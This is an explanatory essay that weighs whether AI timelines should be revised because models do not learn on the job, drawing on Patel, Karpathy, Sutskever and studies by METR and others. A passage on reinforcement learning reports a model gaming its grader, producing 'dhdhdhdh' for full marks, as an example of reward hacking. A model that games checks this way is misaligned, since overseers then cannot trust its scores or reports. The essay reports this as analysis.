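# Should AI timelines be revised because AI systems do not learn on the job?

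## What does it mean that AI systems do not learn on the job?

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, gain nearly all of their abilities in training, before any customer uses them, whereas people gain many of theirs at work. Suppose a company that publishes video interviews hires an editor and, on the same day, starts using an AI model for the same tasks. After six months, the editor knows what excites the host, what the channel's audience responds to and which of her own habits waste time. The model has the same abilities it had on the first day, plus any notes and files someone has saved for it. A correction it followed well for an afternoon in the second month is lost unless someone saved it.

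In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) compared AI with an editor like this one to identify what AI still lacks, and argued that the lack would hold back the automation of office work for years. Forecasters, researchers and heads of AI companies have disputed the point since. The ability at issue is on-the-job learning, which means lasting improvement at a particular job that comes from doing it and getting feedback, by whatever mechanism. The improvement could therefore be stored in the model itself or in files outside it, and much of the dispute is about that difference.

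### From training to the end of a session

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. In the longest stage of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network. The network repeatedly assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. In later stages, developers adjust the weights again so that the model follows instructions, behaves acceptably and solves problems. After release, the weights normally stay the same. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights.

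Companies have practical reasons for not letting a model's weights change as it works. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the cost of training infrastructure, the risk of damaging older abilities, and the evaluation and safety checks that every update would need. Letting users change the weights would also invite abuse. Malicious users could teach the model racism, and even well-meaning ones could erode its earlier training. Giving each user a separate set of weights would make the model more expensive to run, because data centres keep costs down by answering thousands of requests at once from one shared set. A rough calculation in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* suggests that serving a model like DeepSeek V3 efficiently takes more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text, and that serving one person from a private set of weights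 might take a hundred times as much computing.

Companies replace their models with new versions, and the video company may find the new one better at choosing clips. But that improvement comes from the developer's general training, and the new version has no more information about this host than the old one did. A few products do update their models' weights from use. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, trains on which suggestions they accept, across more than 400 million requests a day according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. This training produces one model for all users, so it is no substitute for an editor who learns what one employer likes.

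A model's context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time, limits what it can pick up during use. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels. Video fills a window much faster, at around a million tokens an hour, so six months of footage would be far too long to fit.

The model keeps a very detailed record of the text in its context window. For every token it reads, it computes and stores a block of numbers that it consults when processing later tokens. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay compares the size of this record with that of the weights in Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion 16-bit weights. The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights provide about 0.075 bits of storage per training token (70 billion × 16 ÷ 15 trillion). The context record takes 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million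 times as much. These figures measure storage, not knowledge, but they help explain why a model can reproduce a detail from a document in its context window, and why nobody can let the record grow for years.

In-context learning is when a model adapts to what is in its context window without any change to its weights. For example, Patel sometimes drafts an essay with a model, paragraph by paragraph. The model's first few suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it his version, the next suggestion can be good. The model loses this grasp of his style when the session ends.

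The common remedy is external memory, meaning notes, summaries or files that a system writes in one session and reads in a later one. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) tested this on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 10% without notes to 99% once it could record an approach that worked and retrieve it for later puzzles. This is close to the best case for notes, because one method can be reused from puzzle to puzzle. In Patel's experience, the coding assistant Claude Code often reversed an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the summary that replaced the full session left out the reason for it.

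### Putting experience into the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The video company could train the model on raw transcripts paired with its editor's corrected versions. A cheap form called low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Google already lets business customers do this with its Gemini models. Transformer compares the extra weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small amendments but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

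Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks replaces the examples with trial and error. For example, a developer has a thousand copies of the model each try to add a missing feature to a software project. Automatic tests mark each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. The method needs tasks that a computer can mark and then reset for another try. Editing an interview so that a particular audience stays to the end is hard to mark and cannot be reset.

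Both methods have low sample efficiency, meaning that a model improves only a little from each example or attempt, so they need a lot of data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as practice. For language, the same essay compares the roughly 200 million tokens a person encounters by adulthood with the tens to hundreds of trillions used for a leading model. One host's corrections over six months are very little data in comparison. Yet a model may need only one of those corrections to improve within a session, so it is fair to say that AI learns inefficiently in training, but not in context.

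New training can also destroy old abilities, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a model on six sets of 500 facts, one set after another. After the five later rounds, the model kept 19.3% of its recall of the first set. When half of the material in each new round came from earlier sets, it kept 84.8%. This rehearsal requires the developer to store all the old material, and it recovers only part of the loss. Average recall over the six sets was 31.0% with rehearsal, compared with 61.2% when the same model was trained on all 3,000 facts at once.

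### Three claims under one phrase

People who say that AI systems do not learn on the job may mean that the systems' weights do not change with use, that the systems do not get better at a given job, or that they learn more slowly than a person would. Participants in the debate conflate these claims, but one can be true while another is false.

The term "continual learning" adds to the confusion because it has several definitions. In the classical sense, described in the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model meets k tasks in turn and updates its weights at each step. The aim is to keep the summed expected error over all k tasks low, although the data for earlier tasks are no longer fully available. Patel's later essays use the term for weight updates that come from deployment. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) also counts changes to the harness,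 the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and stored notes, and runs its whole test with the weights frozen. A model that keeps good notes but never updates its weights can therefore count as learning continually under this definition, but not under the first two. The essay *Continual Learning* argues that storage is not enough, because a system may retrieve an experience perfectly and still not generalise from it.

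Tablan and colleagues describe a system that improves while its weights stay fixed. Their models handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each, with about 700 policy documents to search. After every conversation, the model wrote a short rule into an external memory. When the feedback was only whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without the memory. When the feedback also included the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 requests it had never solved without the memory. This fuller feedback raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

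Employees of the company that makes the memory system wrote the paper. The test repeated the same requests, so a note could already contain the answer to the model's next problem. Reusing earlier answers is a real part of many jobs, but it is much less than what the editor learns in six months, and a 40% success rate would be too low for a bank clerk to keep the job.

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to learning from scratch. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules, so that a model could not recall the answer from training. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion but hard work does not. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between rounds while the underlying rules stayed the same. Each model played five or ten rounds of a game with frozen weights. They measured learning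 by subtracting the average score in the first two or three rounds from the average in the last two or three, on a normalised scale. Without a record of earlier rounds, Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1. With the full record in the context window, Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points and Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4.

So for these models the claim that the weights do not change is true, and the claim that the system does not improve is false, provided that something carries the experience forward. The claim about speed is harder to judge. Li and colleagues had people play the same games, and compared them with models that ran in a harness with file and calculation tools:

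| Player | Best score | Average score | Learning gain | Rise per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top human | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Top five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |

The top human improved faster per round than any model and reached a higher peak. The top five together improved more slowly than either model in the table, even though Li and colleagues picked them for their high scores, which if anything biases the comparison in the humans' favor. So models do not always learn more slowly than people on short text games. But ten rounds of a game are a weak guide to six months with one employer, where the feedback is vaguer and there is far more to remember.

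A system whose weights change with use might still perform poorly on the job. The model in *In-Cell Learning* changed its weights six times and lost most of the first set of facts in the process.

### What the forecasts are about

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some defined capability. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of that happening. In June 2025 Patel gave a median of 2028 for an AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. The median doesn't show the shape of the distribution, which Patel described as roughly lognormal, with much of the probability in this decade and a long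 tail after it. He could therefore take 2028 seriously as a date for superhuman AI and also think that the world might look fairly normal into the 2040s. Evidence about learning could lengthen that tail a lot while moving the median only a little.

Many forecasts start from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. *Continual Learning Exam* observes that tests that score each task independently measure how well a system solves tasks, not how it improves with practice. A longer horizon therefore does not show whether a model does its fortieth job for the same employer better than its first. The distinction becomes less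 clear at horizons of several months, since hardly anyone finishes a six-month project without learning about it along the way.

Patel's two dates, given on the same day, are four years apart because they concern different abilities. Other forecasters' milestones also differ in the abilities they require. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when the automated coder will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A broader milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that could fully automate about 95% of knowledge work. Still broader definitions of AGI have no economic test. One by Hendrycks and colleagues, which the essay *Continual Learning* discusses, requires AI to match a well-educated adult across the whole range of cognitive abilities, including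 long-term memory storage. The essay reports that the models of 2025 scored effectively zero on that ability.

Under that last definition, the gap delays AGI whether or not any employer would notice it. The gap may matter little for the automated coder, because code is text, tests can check it, and much of a project's history is already in files that a model can read, although engineers also know things about a codebase that nobody has written down. The 95% target includes the video editor and everyone else whose value lies in knowing one employer's business, so a system that could not improve at a given job might reach the coding milestone on schedule but reach the 95% target years late.

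Slow learning, which means needing many more examples than a person does, is a separate issue. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even very inefficient learning can be worth the cost for tasks that many customers share. It is a problem when the experience needed is specific to one workplace and that workplace offers only a little of it. The essay therefore asks whether automating white-collar work requires human-level sample efficiency, and whether automating AI research does, since the answer could be different.

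## Why would this gap push timelines back?

A developer could hope to automate most office work soon, even with a model whose weights are frozen, by training it in advance on so many tasks that little is left to learn on the job. Anyone who argues for longer timelines has to explain why that would fail. Patel has given the fullest explanation, in two essays from 2025 and two from 2026. His argument rests on five premises, some much easier to test than others.

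1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Their raw intelligence matters less. Economists can test this by measuring how much workers improve with time in a job, and how much of the improvement they lose when they change employers.
2. Users cannot teach current models this way. Researchers can test this by giving a model weeks of similar work, with feedback, and seeing whether its results keep improving.
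3. Models can therefore do many parts of a job but not the whole job. Employers can test this, slowly and at some expense, by handing whole jobs over to models.
4. Training in advance cannot fill the gap, because too much of each job is specific to one workplace. This is partly testable, by comparing how models do in jobs that need a lot of local knowledge and in jobs that need little.
5. AI that learns on the job as well as people do is several years away. This is a forecast, so only waiting can settle it, although crude early versions would be evidence about the date.

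### A hundred hours of podcast tools

Patel's evidence that users cannot teach models comes from producing his podcast. By June 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools on top of language models for this work. He asked the models to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, find clips worth posting and write essays with him. These tasks are short and self-contained, and they start and end with text, so a language model ought to be good at them. He rated the results 5/10. His main complaint was that the models did not get better with use. He could keep adjusting the instructions, but he never saw them improve the way his editors had, who learned without anyone designing a training programme for each part of their work.

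One person's rating of his own tools, using the models of early 2025, is weak evidence. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a hundred hours is nothing compared with the work that could go into such tools, though he agreed that more would have been a bad use of Patel's time. In a comment under Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve these particular tasks. He added that the AI could even run the training itself, though nobody offers this as an easy-to-use feature.

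Even if they are both right about the podcast, a weaker version of the argument would still hold. A human editor can improve without an engineer's help. If a model needs a separate training run for every small task, a company will pay to train it on the few tasks that are worth the trouble and leave the rest to people. But a good product could remove much of that cost and inconvenience. The podcast is better evidence that teaching a model is too much trouble today than that it can't be done.

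Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Normally a child blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to a new student who has never played. However often the teacher refines the notes, no student will be able to play Charlie Parker just from reading them. Patel made a stronger claim on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. Even if an infinite line of students wrote notes for each other, he thinks no text they could produce would let one of them play well at the first attempt.

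The analogy is persuasive partly because playing the saxophone depends on muscles and hearing, which text can't train. Much office work doesn't depend on skills of that kind. A note that the host hates long introductions is useful to a new editor on her first morning, and a model that reads it can already write fluently, whereas the saxophone student is a beginner. Short written rules also improved the bank-service models that Tablan and colleagues tested. The analogy fits best where a worker has learned something she couldn't write down, such as when a clip feels too slow. How much it supports a delay depends on how much of a job relies on such knowledge.

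Greenblatt also disputed whether AI is missing a different kind of learning. His best guess is that people learn at work mostly by noticing, or being told by a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning could do the same. He thinks it works worse for AI because models learn less from each attempt, and because their judgments of their own work tend to become unreliable once training starts to exploit the mistakes in them. Both problems are matters of degree, and models were improving on both. If he is right, the gap could shrink steadily as models improve, without anyone having to discover a new method.

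### Training on every skill in advance

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Patel's podcast that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel disagreed, estimating that if progress stopped in mid-2025, without models improving at learning, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite his transcripts, but it couldn't learn his preferences, so he still paid a person to do it.

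The 25% figure is a guess that nobody can check, because AI progress did not stop. It also allows for a lot of disruption, since losing even a fifth of office jobs would be enormous. Greenblatt agreed that massive white-collar automation was unlikely without further progress. The harder question was whether the progress already under way, mostly from training on more and more tasks, would be enough to bring about that automation.

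In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that the gap would not close soon. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learned to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that teaching these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't, since people don't rehearse every program they might need before they start work. He also asked why a company that expected to automate AI research soon would teach its models to make PowerPoint slides, which an AI researcher hardly needs. He concluded that the companies expect their models to remain bad at learning new work.

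Patel's clearest case was robotics. With very little practice, a person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control and do useful work with them, so the hardware is good enough. But the software can't learn as the person does, so developers still have to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the whole approach with expert systems, an older kind of AI in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge directly into code. Now companies pay doctors and people with PhDs to write out examples of their reasoning, and train models to imitate them. Millidge said this had moved him slightly towards longer timelines.

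Patel thinks workers do a hundred things a day that need judgement or context from the job, and that these differ between people and from day to day for the same person. For example, a biologist who expected AI to take a long time was asked at a dinner what it would struggle with. She described a recent task of deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel objects that it wouldn't be worth doing, because the training would have to fit the way this particular lab prepares its slides, and then someone would have to start again for the lab's next small task.

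A good economic reply is that teaching a skill once for all customers costs less than having each customer teach it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs consists of company-specific skills and context.

So the dilemma's effect on timelines depends on how much of a job is the same everywhere. If 90% is, training in advance could automate most of the job even if the model learned nothing from its employer. If only half is, and the rest is mixed into every task, the employer still needs a person.

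Patel also infers too much from the spending on practice environments. A company that expects its models to teach themselves in three years can still make money from better Excel skills next quarter. Its spending suggests that it doesn't expect this training to become pointless before the investment pays off, but provides little evidence about the 2030s.

A more serious objection is that the training might itself produce the ability to learn. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, suggested this in a comment on the December essay. Training on enormous amounts of text gave models a common-sense understanding of the world that nobody taught them item by item. Perhaps practice in thousands of different environments, Excel among them, would likewise produce agents that can take notes and work things out in an unfamiliar workplace. By June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast described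 this as the main research bet of the AI companies and called its success an open empirical question. That is a softer position than saying the approach is doomed if human-like learners are close.

### How the argument leads to 2032

Patel gave even odds that AI would handle a small firm's taxes by 2028 and learn as humans do by 2032. The argument about learning mainly supports the later date. He reached 2028 by judging that AI was about as good at operating a computer as GPT-2 had been at language, and OpenAI had needed four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He had no trend to extend for 2032. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, but GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, and another seven years seemed long enough for someone to find a way.

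That is a hunch about how fast research moves. In his reply to the June essay, Kokotajlo thought that he and Patel roughly agreed on the tax milestone and seriously disagreed only about when AI would learn flexibly on the job. Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would do so by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. Both thought that current models lacked the ability, so the difference of about four years between their forecasts for learning came from different views of how soon researchers would solve the problem.

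A delay of a few years could also turn into a much longer one. Companies had been increasing the computing power used to train leading models more than fourfold each year, and Patel argued that this could not continue beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and money. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the easier improvements would run out. On this view, if nobody has solved on-the-job learning by the early 2030s, the chance of solving it in any given year falls.

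### Why a later start could mean faster change

Patel's view makes him more cautious about the next few years and more excited about the decades after them. A human editor can explain only part of what she learns to her colleagues, but Patel expects that copies of a model working in thousands of companies could combine what each had learned. A single system would then be learning almost every job in the economy at once, and he thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even without further improvement in its algorithms.

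Greenblatt's figures suggest the jump could be large. He estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of perhaps 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon be using 10²⁷ for a single training run, enough for over 3,000 human lifetimes. An AI that learned as much as a person does from the same amount of data and computing would therefore become vastly more capable than any person almost immediately. But he also concludes that the change will be slower if efficient learning turns out to need far more computing than the brain uses.

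In his December essay, Patel qualified this picture by saying that he did not expect one company to solve the problem and dominate the market. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might not see anything important that the others had missed. Competitors would also work out how the first version of the feature had been built and soon copy it. In August 2026, though, he predicted on Dwarkesh Podcast that learning from use would give leading companies a lasting advantage. The company with the best model would get the most difficult work and the most useful feedback. Its customers would also find it hard to leave, because changing models would be like firing an employee who had been there for months. Patel doesn't reconcile the two accounts. In both, the ability would be very valuable, but they differ on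 how fast the leader would pull ahead.

If Patel is right, widespread automation is less likely in the next few years and more likely in the period just after AI systems start to learn well on the job. A forecaster who agrees with him should therefore not move every milestone back by the same number of years.

### What changed between June 2025 and August 2026

Patel still claims that models need to learn on the job, but he has become less sure that this is hard to achieve. In June 2025 he could not see how human-like learning could arrive within a few years. He considered whether a model might invent practice problems for itself after general feedback, but thought that sounded really hard.

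In December Patel thought AI companies would probably release an early, limited ability to learn from use in 2026 and call it continual learning, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He expected automating about 95% of knowledge work to take a decade or two. By 2030, he predicted, companies would have made significant progress on learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but people would have found other abilities that AI still lacked. He admitted that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work.

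That admission supports longer timelines, because solving this problem may reveal other missing abilities. It is also a reason to trust his diagnosis less, because he was wrong about what earlier models lacked, and on-the-job learning could be another plausible but wrong guess.

Patel's June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast was more optimistic about solutions. It gave the opposing case at length, including the possibility that six months of work might one day fit inside a context window. Patel still thought the lessons would have to go into the weights, but he no longer thought the design of the models was the basic obstacle, and he listed several ways to put the lessons there that ought to work. These now included having a model invent its own practice, which he called "dreaming" and described as speculative. He now attributed more of the difficulty to the small amount of data that a single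 workplace provides and to jobs that a model can't rehearse in simulation. He imagined that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up, and then have what it had learned trained into its weights.

Patel restated the need for learning in one paragraph of his 7 August 2026 essay and spent the rest on what would happen once it worked. Neither of his 2026 essays gives a new even-odds date. An early system at the end of 2027 would be compatible with 2032 for the full ability, since he had always expected a crude version to come first. But he once saw no obvious way to make AI systems learn on the job and has now described how it might work in 18 months, so he is probably more hopeful than he was, and it would be a mistake to quote 2032 as his current forecast.

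### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a longer estimate for different reasons. In *AGI is still a decade away* (Patel, 2025), an interview published on 17 October 2025, he said it would take about ten years to build agents that could work like an employee or an intern. He said current agents lacked intelligence, were not good enough with images and other non-text material, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. On-the-job learning is one item on this list, whereas Patel treats it as the main problem. Asked why ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said he had watched about 15 years of predictions in the field, the problems looked difficult but solvable, and when he averaged it out it felt like a decade. He did not base the number on an estimate of how long any one problem would take.

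Karpathy's explanation of the learning gap starts with sleep. During the day a person accumulates something like the contents of a context window, and during sleep the brain somehow moves part of it into its own weights. Models have no such stage. Karpathy imagined one in which a model reviews what happened, generates practice material from it and trains on the result, perhaps changing only a small set of weights for each user. But the material a model generates is much less varied than it looks. He said that if you ask ChatGPT for a joke again and again, you get only about three, and that a model that trains too much on its own output gets worse. Patel's "dreaming" would face the same problem.

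Karpathy had a problem similar to the biologist's with her slides. He had written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small chatbot from scratch, and had deliberately made parts of it unusual. The coding models kept misunderstanding it. For example, he had written his own method for coordinating eight processors, and the models kept trying to make him use the standard one. Patel would say they had failed to learn how this particular workplace does things. Karpathy thought they remembered too much about how code is usually written, and he wants developers to strip out most of a model's factual knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look things up. His example is a year old, and by June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast assumed that anyone who used models for coding had seen them handle longer and more ambitious projects.

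Karpathy is harsher than Patel about reinforcement learning. When a model solves a maths problem, training reinforces every step of the successful attempt, including any mistakes along the way. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review the work and decide which parts were good. Developers can ask another model to grade the individual steps, but the model in training learns to exploit the grader's errors. In one case he described, a model's solutions turned into "dhdhdhdh" and the grader gave them full marks. This is the weakness in self-judgement that Greenblatt pointed out, and it matters more on the job than in training because most office work has no answer key to check against.

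### Sutskever's students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the basic problem is generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. In his interview with Patel (2025), *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he says current models resemble an extreme version of the first. Companies train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model that does well on difficult tests can also introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

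Sutskever doesn't think evolution fully explains why people learn better. It may have given us a head start in seeing and moving, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. This suggests to him that people have a better method of learning. He said he had ideas about what it was but could not discuss them.

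Part of it may be what researchers call a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has made a mistake, and can learn from it without finishing the game. A teenager learning to drive can tell immediately that he is driving badly. Sutskever thinks that people's sense of this is very robust, and that value functions would make AI training more efficient. But he doesn't think they would fix generalisation, because in his view anything they can do is also possible without them, only more slowly.

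He agrees with Patel about where this should lead. He said a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He would therefore aim for something like a superintelligent 15-year-old that knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and later becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years (2030 to 2045). He gave no probabilities for the range. His company is trying to develop an alternative to current methods, so he has a commercial interest in the view that those methods will stall.

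These three forecasts of a delay are less independent than they look, so a forecaster should count them as less than three separate pieces of evidence. Patel interviewed both Karpathy and Sutskever. Karpathy was partly repeating points that Patel had already made, and Sutskever praised Patel for insisting on continual learning, meaning picking up knowledge and skills after deployment.

Their reasons also imply different reactions to the same news. Suppose a company released a model that kept every correction its users gave it. Patel's 2032 date would look too late if the model kept improving for six months, as an editor does. The release would solve only one of the problems Karpathy lists. Sutskever would want to know whether correcting one video also improved the next one, with a different subject and guest.

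## How much of knowledge work depends on learning by doing it?

Patel's first premise is that experience on the job matters more than raw intelligence. Hardly anyone doubts that people improve with practice, but timelines depend more on how much of that improvement would carry over to another employer. Some of what the video editor learns in six months would be just as useful elsewhere, such as how to shorten a rambling answer without making the cut obvious. Knowing what excites this particular host is very useful, but the skill is firm-specific and would have almost no value at another company. The case for a long delay rests mostly on firm-specific skills, because developers can train general skills in advance.

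Wages can be a misleading measure of the value of general skill and of knowledge specific to one company. A company has to pay for general skill because rivals would otherwise hire the worker away. No rival will pay for what she knows about her current employer, so that knowledge can be very valuable and hardly affect her salary. Pay can also rise with seniority when output doesn't. Output is the better measure, and the ideal study would record the same people's output before and after they changed employers. The studies that bear most directly on AI don't do this, but they do compare newcomers with longer-serving employees on similar work.

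### Two months' experience that looks like six

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. The company gave its agents an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet. The assistant ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

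Agents improved over many months even without the assistant. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, which summarises the study, agents who never had the assistant resolved about 2.6 problems an hour after ten months, while those who received it in their fifth month resolved about 3.2. The assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% across all agents and by 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. The most experienced agents gained little speed and lost a little quality. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six.

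Experience mattered in this job, but a model could pass on a good part of what experienced agents had learned. The weaker agents began to write more like the stronger ones. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it still did better than they had before they got it, so they had learned something from it.

This is some evidence against Patel's argument, because some of the knowledge involved must have been specific to the company and its software. But there was plenty of experience to train on even for this firm-specific knowledge, unlike at the video company, because thousands of agents were answering questions about the same products.

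People still had to learn the answers before the assistant could suggest them, and it might suggest nothing on topics with too little training data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worry that if the best agents rely on the assistant and contribute fewer answers of their own, later versions will be worse at handling new problems. This would be a bigger problem for a company that replaced all its agents, unless the AI could learn from new problems itself.

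The study can't separate fluent English and patience, which support agents take to their next job, from knowledge of one company's software. Output may also rise with time partly because weaker agents leave early. A person remained in charge of every conversation, so the result is evidence about helping novices but is little evidence about replacing them. The gains may not carry over even to other support work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI help at the Chinese company Alibaba improved interactions with customers but not how often their problems were solved, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents.

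### Maintainers and skilled outsiders

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, compares experience with ability more directly. The paper is from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR usually times its tasks on outside contractors, skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. For one small test, it took real problems from its own codebase and also timed how long the people who maintain that codebase needed to fix them.

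| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Verdict on the contractor's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | Acceptable as it stood |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | Needed changes |
| 9-2 (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | Acceptable as it stood |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | Acceptable, with small flaws |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The description of task 8 was a single sentence about a statistical procedure that failed to reweight some data, and a maintainer presumably knew at once which procedure and why it mattered. Maintainers had what the paper calls context, which is information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. They could guess a bug's cause from earlier bugs, find the right file quickly and judge whether their organisation would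 prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

METR gave the same problems to three models from 2024. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and much less often than the maintainers' times would predict. Task 11 required only simple comments in ten files, yet no model completed it in about 30 attempts. A time horizon measured on contractors may therefore be a better guide to whether AI can replace a capable newcomer than to whether it can replace someone who already knows the work.

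If so, a model with a two-hour horizon measured in contractors' time would have a horizon of only 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. But horizons have been growing exponentially, so a fixed ratio between the two measures means a fixed delay, in this case far less than a decade. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which would take 16 to 28 months at the paper's doubling time of 207 days, or 9 to 17 months if horizons double every four months.

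Four timed pairs are far too few to support a forecast, and the ratio probably overstates the gap on longer work, because a newcomer has to learn her way around a codebase only once, however long the repair takes. There is no contractor time for the only problem that took a maintainer several hours (235 minutes). Some of the contractors' trouble also came from gaps in general knowledge. They had to look up a common data tool and refresh their memory of bootstrapping, a standard statistical method. The models didn't have these gaps, but they had trouble with the size of the codebase.

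The paper extrapolates to a horizon of one month (167 working hours), partly because new employees start to be useful at around that point. A model that could work productively for a month might pick up the context it needs along the way, though it could still lose that context when the project ended.

### Experienced developers with AI help

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with sixteen developers who had plenty of context, having worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

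They expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

Missing context was one of five causes of the slowdown for which the researchers found some evidence. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor to the project. Another said it couldn't know that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated themselves expert at. AI could help a lot with unfamiliar work. One developer, who was using a programming feature for the first time, thought AI had saved him three hours.

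Patel's premise predicts that pattern, but general skill could produce it too. The rating measured experience with a type of task, so a developer could score highly on work he had learned elsewhere. The developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and tidying its output. An unreliable assistant would slow down an expert even if it knew the project perfectly. The sample was too small to separate these causes.

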